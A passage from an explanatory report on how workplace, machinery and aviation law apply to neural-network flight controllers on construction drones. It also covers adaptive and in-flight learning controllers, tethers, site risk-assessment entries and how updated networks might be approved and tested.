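The 1989 directive also requires employers to consult workers or their representatives when they introduce new technology. A safety representative can use this consultation to ask how the neural network responds to gusts and who has tested it. The contractor may not know, and the site coordinator will not normally see the SORA application because the operator sends it to the aviation authority. A sensible coordinator would ask the operator for the drone's wind limit, its minimum distance from people and the loss-of-control rate that the evidence supports.

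In Britain, the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 require a construction phase plan for every project, however small. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 come closest to addressing learned control. Employers must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that control systems are safe, and must allow for the failures and faults expected in use when choosing them. An employer could hardly do that for a neural controller without asking the designer about its known weaknesses. The regulations do not require training records, though, and a good set of flight tests might be enough.

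The American general duty clause requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Being struck by a falling machine is a recognised hazard, though an unusual fault in its neural network may not be, so an employer could not use the novelty of the software as an excuse. The construction standards also require regular inspections by a competent person and training in recognising unsafe conditions. OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, must defer to another agency that already regulates the same working condition, and a drone operator might argue that the FAA does.

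### Flight risks and machine risks

Machinery law places duties on the manufacturer instead of the employer. From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes means of transport by air but includes machinery mounted on them. It also excludes aeronautical products, but only to the extent that the EU's civil aviation regulation already covers the same safety requirements.

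A camera drone may not count as a means of transport. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the law addresses risks from a machine's function, not from the transport of goods, people or animals. A drone photographing a façade transports only its own camera. The 2021 proposal was clearer on such cases, in a passage that the adopted recital lacks. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)202*, the proposal excluded vehicles meant only for transport and treated mobile machines that help with construction work as machinery.

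The aviation exclusion probably settles the matter for flight control. It works risk by risk, so one drone can fall under both sets of rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) draws a similar line for drones sold for the open category, which have to meet machinery rules only for risks unrelated to the safety of the flight. On that basis, the division for three drones would look like this:

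| Drone | Under aviation law | Under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects with a camera | The neural controller, falls and collisions | At most, hazards unrelated to flight, such as a pinched finger in a folding arm |
| Sprays a coating | The same | The pump, hose and nozzle, and any system that stops the spray when someone comes near |
| Drills into the façade | The same | The drill and its guards, and possibly the control of the force on the wall |

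The inspection drone's neural controller is likely to stay outside machinery law even when nobody in aviation has examined it. At SAIL II, the operator need not show the authority that the controller is reliable, so a worker's lawyer might argue that aviation law doesn't really cover it. That argument will probably fail, because the exclusion from machinery law depends on which safety requirements the aviation regulation contains, not on how much evidence an authority collects.

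The drilling drone is the hardest to classify. It has to press against the wall to drill, and if the bit jams, the torque that was turning the bit turns the drone instead. The same network may be keeping the drone upright and setting the pressure on the drill. A manufacturer could separate the two functions in its documentation, but an accident of this kind would involve both. The safest course is to assess the network under both regimes, at least while the drill is touching the wall.

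### Stricter rules for control systems

European Union rules for the spraying and drilling equipment include requirements that SORA lacks. Errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. This covers a bad command from software that has not failed, which EASA's single-failure arguments can miss. The machine must be able to report at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and must record changes to that software. A log of the safety software's versions must cover the five years after each upload.

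Extra rules require machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within their defined task and space, and people must always be able to correct them. If software performs a safety function, the manufacturer must enable the machine to record data about its safety decisions and keep the data for a year. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms that a safety function that relies on self-evolving machine learning belongs to the strictest group of products, for which an independent assessor called a notified body must be involved.

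The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen network counts. The recitals refer to risks that arise during a product's life from the intended evolution of its behaviour, which suggests that the term means learning after sale. On that reading, a frozen network is outside the strictest group. RAPTOR is a less clear case because of its memory. The Commission's guide may eventually help, but in November 2026 IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported that the group writing the drafts on AI safety functions had not yet fully approved them.

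A safety function is one that serves a protective measure. Keeping a drone level is its ordinary work, so a flight controller would not normally qualify. Stopping a spray pump when a worker comes within 5 m would. Suppose the spraying drone uses a neural network to recognise people in camera images:

| The person detector | Route to market |
|---|---|
| Frozen, and sold separately as a protective device | The manufacturer may assess it alone if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise it needs a notified body |
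| Keeps learning on site | A notified body is obligatory |

Even in the second case, the assessor would assess only part of the drone. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) advises that, when the learning system is built into a machine, the assessment covers only that system. It would not cover the neural flight controller, which controls how close the nozzle gets to a worker in a gust. The manufacturer's own risk assessment has to consider how the parts interact, so a contractor should look there for the combined risk.

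### The change made in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery to the list of products that follow their own sectoral rules, as drones already did. Without this change, the AI Act would have applied directly to much AI in machinery. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as data quality and human oversight, so the manufacturer of a spraying drone may eventually have to explain how it trained the drone's person detector.

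Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* expects the change to spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly replaces mechanical safeguards, and that workers can die when it fails. The objection is weakened by the general rules on control systems, which apply from January 2027 whether or not a machine uses AI. There is still a gap of about 18 months after that date, when a manufacturer may sell a frozen person detector without meeting any detailed requirements for its training data. The AI Act would not have imposed such requirements any sooner, because the same amendment postponed its rules for high-risk AI in products to August 2028.

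The new rules do not apply in Great Britain, which has its own machinery regulations. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, they apply in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework. A contractor working in both Belfast and Glasgow may therefore need to check the same sprayer against two sets of rules.

### Tethers

The University of Luxembourg team showed that a tether can keep a drone on the site whatever the network does. The tether protects workers on that site much less. A drone on a 30 m line from the ground can still fall on anyone within 30 m of the anchor, and the line itself can trip people or pull a loose board off a platform.

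An anchor on the roof protects people below much better, because the line can catch the drone before it reaches them. If the anchor is 40 m up and the line, fully stretched, is 36 m long, the drone can't fall below 4 m. To photograph the lowest part of the façade, the crew would need a longer line and would still have to clear the ground. The drone could also swing into the wall or the scaffold after a motor failure, so nobody should work within reach of the swing.

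The line must survive the jerk when it catches the drone. For a drone of mass $m$ that falls a distance $h$ before the line tightens, and a line that then stretches by $s$ like a spring, the peak force is

$$F = \frac{2mg(h+s)}{s}$$

If the façade drone fell 2 m before its line tightened, a stiff line that stretches 10 cm would have to withstand about 990 N, or 42 times the drone's weight. An elastic section that stretches 1 m would reduce the peak force to about 140 N. The designer should apply EASA's safety factor of 1.5 to this peak force rather than to the drone's weight.

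The designer also has to test the network with the tether attached. Fifty metres of line at 5 g per metre adds 250 g, about a tenth of the drone's weight, and the load changes with height. When the line tightens, it pulls suddenly from one side. A network trained only on free flight may push harder against the line and then overshoot when it goes slack. Jerking the line tight a few dozen times over an empty yard would be an inexpensive way to reveal this.

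### Entries for the site's risk assessment

A site risk assessment has to be short enough for a supervisor to use. For the façade drone with a monitor and a backup controller, the entries for the neural controller might be:

| Hazard | Who could be hurt | Precaution | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network sends the drone towards the scaffold | People on the scaffold | Nobody works within 10 m of the drone. The monitor hands over to the PID cascade above 5 m/s | The supervisor clears each section before the flight |
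| The drone falls | People below | Nobody stands within 15 m of the point below the drone, except under a canopy strong enough to stop it | A ground observer can halt the flight |
| People watch the drone instead of their work | Crane operators, drivers and anyone near an edge | No flights during crane lifts. The crew announces each flight | The supervisor reviews distractions weekly |
| The motors start while someone handles the drone | The pilot and helpers | The network cannot start the motors. A physical switch cuts their power | The pilot tests the switch every morning |
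| The drone carries a different network from the one assessed | Everyone on site | No flight until the operator has explained the change and the supervisor has reviewed these entries | The pilot compares the file's digital fingerprint with the one recorded here |

The 10 m in the first row comes from the stopping distance. If the monitor reacts at 5 m/s and the drone keeps accelerating at 4 m/s² for another half second before braking at 4 m/s², it stops after about 9.1 m. The 15 m in the second row is the drone's ballistic buffer at inspection speed. Both figures depend on the monitor working, so the operator should be able to show test results for it. Without a monitor, the distances must be based on the drone's full speed, and on most city sites that means flying when nobody else is at work.

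The supervisor should review the entries whenever the site changes, because new sheeting on a scaffold can redirect the wind and a new hoist may stand where the drone was meant to brake. Workers should also have an easy way to report odd movements. A scaffolder 15 m from the drone may notice a wobble that the pilot, looking at a screen on the ground, has missed.

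## Controllers that change after approval

A supervisor can identify the network a drone carries by the digital fingerprint of its parameter file, but only if the file stays the same. Some controllers adjust themselves during flight, and some designers retrain their networks every few weeks. In either case, evidence about the approved controller may not apply to the one flying.

### Four kinds of change

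| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional adaptive law | A few estimates or gains, within bounds the engineer sets | The equations |
| A network with a memory, such as RAPTOR | The memory, at every step | The network's parameters |
| Learning in flight | The network's parameters, every few seconds | The method of updating them |
| Retraining between flights | Usually every parameter | Each version, until the next one replaces it |

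EASA's 2024 concept paper limits its machine-learning guidance to models that are "frozen" at approval and excludes online learning, which rules out networks that learn in flight. A network retrained between flights can meet the condition because each version stays fixed while it flies, though each version is also a new model.

The other two kinds are less clear. A conventional adaptive law isn't machine learning if an engineer wrote all of it, so it counts as ordinary software. A PID cascade also has a value that changes in flight, because its integral term accumulates past errors, but engineers don't call that learning. RAPTOR's memory plays a similar role, so the network is probably frozen in EASA's sense.

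Designers could remove some of the doubt by listing every value that changes in flight and stating when each one resets. If all the values reset before take-off, each flight starts from a state that the designer has tested, whereas a drone that saves them may start with estimates from different weather, such as a gale the day before.

### Adapting a few coefficients

Conventional adaptive control keeps the engineer's controller and adds a running estimate of whatever is disturbing the aircraft. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* gives L1 adaptive control as a representative method. L1 adaptive control adapts quickly and limits how far the aircraft strays during adaptation.

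O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, combined this idea with a neural network. Their controller estimates the force of the air on the drone as

$$\hat f = a_1\,\phi_1(x) + a_2\,\phi_2(x) + \dots$$

where $x$ describes the drone's motion and motor commands. A network learned the functions $\phi$ from 12 minutes of flight in six steady winds of up to 6.1 m/s, and then stayed fixed. In flight, an equation adjusts only the coefficients $a$, using both the drone's position error and the error in the predicted force.

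The test drone weighed 2.6 kg, was 85 cm wide and ran PX4, so it was much closer to the façade drone than a Crazyflie is. It flew figure-eights in front of a wall of fans, with these tracking errors:

| Controller | No wind | 12.1 m/s | Varying from 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with an integral term | 11.9 cm | 23.9 cm | 31.2 cm |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.6 cm | 22.7 cm | 13.0 cm |
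| INDI, which infers the force from measured acceleration | 7.3 cm | 10.7 cm | 11.1 cm |
| Neural-Fly | 3.2 cm | 9.4 cm | 7.6 cm |

Neural-Fly was the most accurate in every wind, including winds twice as strong as any in its training. In the strongest steady wind, however, it beat INDI, which involves no learning, by only 12%. Each result comes from six laps lasting 38 seconds in total, which is too short to reveal a rare loss of control. When the network had learned from a different drone, weighing 1.4 kg, the error in a 12.1 m/s wind rose only to 10.2 cm, which suggests that some evidence from one aircraft could apply to another.

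Adaptive laws can learn wrong coefficients when the drone's motion varies little. Suppose the force along the wall is $a_1 + a_2 v$, where $v$ is the drone's speed. While the drone hovers, $v$ is zero and the data contain no information about $a_2$, so sensor noise may push it to a wrong value. An error of 0.4 N per m/s in $a_2$ will put the controller's force estimate off by 2 N as soon as the drone moves at 5 m/s. Engineers call motion varied enough to determine every coefficient "persistent excitation". O'Connell and colleagues prove, for their model of the aircraft, that the drone stays stable even without it.

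Whether Neural-Fly counts as frozen depends on how an authority describes it. The network is fixed, and an authority could treat its adapted coefficients like the estimates in an ordinary adaptive law. But O'Connell and colleagues describe the adaptation as online learning and group it with methods that retrain the last layer of a network.

### Learning in flight

O'Connell and colleagues warn that adapting a whole network can produce unpredictable outputs and make the drone unstable, but more recent systems still adapt the whole network. *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) starts with a controller trained for about 15 seconds in a simple simulator. During flight, a second network learns how the real drone's motion differs from the simulation. Every five seconds, the system retrains the controller in the corrected simulator and sends the new parameters to the drone.

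They compared this in simulation with a fixed network that receives an estimate of the disturbance:

| Controller | Circle, small disturbance | Circle, large disturbance | Figure-eight, small disturbance | Figure-eight, large disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 0.040 m | Crashed | 0.082 m | Crashed |
| Parameters updated in flight | 0.135 m | 0.349 m | 0.045 m | 0.137 m |

The large disturbance was twice the maximum used to train the fixed network, so the crashes are better evidence of what happens outside a controller's training range than of a general weakness in fixed networks. On the circle with a small disturbance, the fixed network was three times as accurate.

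The errors also come from the last 10 seconds of each minute-long flight, after the updates had taken effect. Before any updates, the same controller hovered 1.23 m off target under the large disturbance, which could take the façade drone most of the way to the wall. In real flights, a 190 g quadrotor carrying an extra 70 g in a fan's wind needed two or three updates, or 10 to 15 seconds, to compensate. A desktop workstation did the computing, and a motion-capture system tracked the drone.

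Pan and colleagues also tried training a small add-on while leaving the original parameters unchanged, which worked about as well. A fingerprint check of only the original file would miss this change, so the check has to cover everything that affects the controller's commands.

*Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues for learning in flight because a fixed controller has to fly cautiously to allow for draining batteries and worn parts. As it learned, the paper's system raised a quadrotor's top speed from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flight. Two minutes of training cut the time for an inspection task in strong wind by 42%.

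The saving would be useful to a contractor, but flying faster requires larger safety distances. With a half-second delay and braking of 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows from 1.5 m to 10.3 m. The ballistic buffer from a height of 40 m grows from 6 m to 21 m. If the operator had planned the flight for 2 m/s, the drone could need more space than its approved volume allows in less than two minutes. A speed limit in ordinary code outside the network would prevent this but give up some of the saving.

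### The X-15 accident

The best-known accident involving adaptive flight control killed the pilot Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. He was flying an X-15, a rocket plane operated by NASA and the US Air Force. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA analysis, his aircraft was the only X-15 with an adaptive control system, and it went out of control at 230,000 feet (about 70 km) and close to Mach 5.

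NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the accident to an electrical fault in an onboard experiment. It describes the adaptive control system, which had worked on earlier flights, as a contributor. According to The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017), the adaptive system made the aircraft pitch up and down as it fell into thicker air, and the motion grew until the aircraft broke apart.

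A much simpler system can go wrong in a similar way. Let a controller correct an error $x$ with gain $k$, on an aircraft whose controls have effectiveness $b$:

$$x_{\text{next}} = (1 - kb)\,x$$

An adaptive law keeps $kb$ at 0.5, so the error halves at each step. In thin air the control surfaces have little effect, and if $b$ falls to a fifth of its normal value, the law makes the gain $k$ five times larger. If the aircraft then drops into thick air before $k$ can come back down, $kb$ reaches 2.5. Each correction then overshoots, and the error grows by 50% at every step.

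Adaptation can also hide a problem until there is no margin left. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) reports that a real quadrotor with 35% extra payload followed its path better with adaptation than without. If the façade drone's total weight rose by 35%, its thrust-to-weight ratio would fall from 2.04 to 1.51, and to about 1.22 on a weak battery. It might still take perfect photographs but lack the thrust to handle a gust. A persistent downward force in the adapted values during calm air suggests overloading or worn motors. The drone should therefore log these values, and the crew should stop flying when they reach a set limit.

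Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in simulation with a detailed model of its controller, then used later theory to design a "provably correct" controller. NASA borrowed ideas from the X-15's system for its Space Launch System rocket. Engineers concluded that adaptation needs limits and a stability proof, which are harder to provide when the adapting part is a network with thousands of parameters.

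### Conformity with the authorised configuration

SORA addresses changes to the aircraft mainly through OSO 7. In EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), this objective requires the operator to check periodically that the drone is safe to fly and matches its flight manual and authorised configuration. These checks are separate from the inspections before and after each flight.

OSO 7 applies at every SAIL. At SAIL I and II, the operator declares that it has a procedure and a trained crew. At SAIL III and IV, it also needs checklists and evidence of training. At SAIL V and VI, the authority or its designated body validates both the procedure and the training.

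The operator can only compare the drone with a description, and EASA expects the designer to supply one by defining the allowed configuration. For the four kinds of change, it might look like this:

| Kind of change | Allowed configuration | Operator's check |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional adaptive law | Software version and bounds on each estimate | Read the version, the bounds and the latest estimates |
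| A network with a memory | Parameter file and rule for clearing the memory | Compare the fingerprint and confirm that the memory clears |
| Learning in flight | Starting file, update software and fixed outer limits | Restore the starting file before each flight |
| Retraining between flights | List of released files | Compare the fingerprint with the list |

The controller in the third row meets the wording of OSO 7 only if the authority accepts an update method as part of the drone's configuration. Otherwise, the drone stops conforming about five seconds after it starts learning.

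A conformity check also can't show whether a newly released file performs well. Under the EU drone regulation, an operator needs an updated authorisation after a significant change to the operation or to the mitigation measures listed in the authorisation. A new network that flies the same route at the same speed arguably changes neither. At SAIL I to III, the designer could therefore release it, add it to the list and renew its declaration without the authority knowing. However, if the new network drifts further in gusts, the operator has to enlarge the contingency volume, and it is then hard to argue that the operation hasn't changed.

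At SAIL IV, the designer should agree with EASA in advance which updates would require reopening the design verification report. For certified aircraft, EU rules treat a change as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as reliability. A designer who has retrained a flight controller would struggle to show the change has no such effect without new tests.

The operator's change procedure can limit the damage from a bad release by requiring that a new network be loaded onto a few drones first. Suppose a new network loses control once in 50 flight hours. If a contractor loads it onto 25 drones that each fly five hours a day, the contractor can expect two or three losses of control on the first day. If only two drones carry it, the expected number is 0.2, and the other 23 keep working with the old network. Contractors who retrain a network on their own flight data also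 take on the designer's job and need someone able to do it.

### EASA's position on learning in operation

Under EASA's proposed AI rules, "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments", according to an agency statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Designers would instead train offline and introduce new versions through controlled, documented changes, and performance in service would be monitored for decline.

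According to the same statement, the proposal would prevent "adaptive or continuous learning" in safety-related AI. An authority could apply that term to changes in Neural-Fly's coefficients as well as its network, or only to changes in the network. Given Neural-Fly's results in wind, a ban on all adaptation could make drones less safe, so the final rules should define the term.

The 2026 draft of EASA's concept paper is unlikely to allow much more change after approval. It covers reinforcement learning, but most flight controllers trained that way stop learning before release. The working group for the industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 has likewise aimed the first edition at networks trained offline. EASA lists configuration control as part of AI assurance and warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, but it does not specify how much new evidence an update needs.

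### Approving a range of adaptation

An authority could approve a range of coefficient values instead of a single controller. The designer would list the coefficients, cap each one and its rate of change in ordinary code, and provide evidence for the whole range. This suits conventional adaptive laws and Neural-Fly better than RAPTOR, because the 16 numbers in RAPTOR's memory have no stated physical meaning that an engineer could use to set sensible caps.

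The range is a compromise between safety and usefulness. A 12.1 m/s wind pushes on the drone about four times as hard as a 6.1 m/s wind, the strongest in Neural-Fly's training. Caps based on the training flights would restrict the controller in stronger winds, where the conventional controller did worst.

Testing each setting separately is also not enough. Take a drone with two errors, $x$ and $y$, and two settings:

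$$A:\ (x, y) \to (2y,\ 0) \qquad\qquad B:\ (x, y) \to (0,\ 2x)$$

Under either setting alone, both errors vanish within two steps. But if the controller alternates between them, starting with B, an error of $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0, 2)$, then $(4, 0)$, and keeps quadrupling every two steps. The designer therefore has to verify, by proof or testing, how the controller behaves while the adaptation law is changing its settings. Even then, the evidence would not cover faults that the adaptation hides.

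### Approving the update procedure

Another option is to approve a plan for producing new versions, as the US Food and Drug Administration already does for medical devices. For a drone, the plan would specify what may change, which data the designer may use, which tests every version must pass and how the operator returns to the previous version. This approach fits EASA's preference for controlled offline updates, and a company that retrains monthly would not have to submit a new application each time.

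How well this works depends on how often the designer updates. Suppose retraining produces a dangerous network 2% of the time and the tests catch 95% of those. One release in 1,000 is then dangerous. With monthly updates, the chance of releasing at least one in a year is

$$1 - 0.999^{12} \approx 1.2\%$$

A controller that updates every five seconds does so 720 times an hour, and the same formula gives 51% for one hour of flight. That figure somewhat overstates the risk because successive versions resemble each other, but a plan that works for monthly updates still can't be extended to learning in flight.

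The authority would also have to accept the 2% and 95% figures. The designer could estimate the 2% by repeating the training many times, and the 95% by running the tests on deliberately flawed networks. Neither estimate would show that the version now on the drone is safe.

### Adaptation behind a monitor

A fixed monitor and backup controller can limit the harm from any kind of change, including learning in flight. With the false-alarm and backup failure rates used earlier for the façade drone, and a monitor that catches 95% of dangerous commands, the SAIL III limit allows the network to give a dangerous command at a rate $r$ of at most

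$$0.0004 + 0.052\,r \le 0.001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \le 0.0115$$

or about once in 87 hours. A frozen network that meets this figure in tests should keep meeting it in the same conditions. An adapting one may get worse, so the operator should count the handovers and restore an earlier version if they become more frequent. A system like that of Ren and colleagues, which keeps speeding up, will probably reach the monitor's limits more often than a cautious one.

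The backup also has to be able to fly the aircraft in its current condition. If the network has gradually adapted to a heavy camera and worn propellers, the PID cascade may take over in an emergency and find the drone has become too different for it to control well. The monitor could guard against this by requiring the drone to land once the adapted values show that the drone is outside the cascade's tested range. The crew could also test the cascade by flying the drone with it for a minute each morning.

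### A fixed set of tests for every version

The designer could instead run every version through the same tests, but which controller looks better depends on the tests chosen. If Pan and colleagues had tested only the circle with a small disturbance, the fixed network would have looked clearly better, and they would not have learned that it crashes under a larger disturbance.

Comparing each version with its predecessor makes the tests more informative. Suppose both fly the same 3,000 gusts and get different results in only ten of them, with the new version losing control in nine and the old one in one. If the two were equally good, a split at least that bad for the new version would happen about 1% of the time:

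$$\frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.011$$

The total number of losses might still be small enough to pass, but the designer would have good reason to withhold the release.

A fixed test set becomes less useful as the designer learns its contents, because later training may improve performance only in those 3,000 gusts. The authority or an independent laboratory could keep some of the tests secret and replace them regularly. A final stage with real fans and a real wall would catch some errors common to all the simulated tests.

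Simulated tests can be fast enough to run between flights. The workstation used by Pan and colleagues simulated 900 seconds of flight in about 1.5 seconds while training the network. At that speed, 3,000 one-minute gusts would take five minutes, which is too long for updates every five seconds but short enough for a battery change. The drone could collect data in the air, update its network on the ground and take off again only if the new version passed. But the simulator is fast largely because it uses a simple model of the aircraft, so a network could pass and still mishandle the turbulence at the corner of a building.
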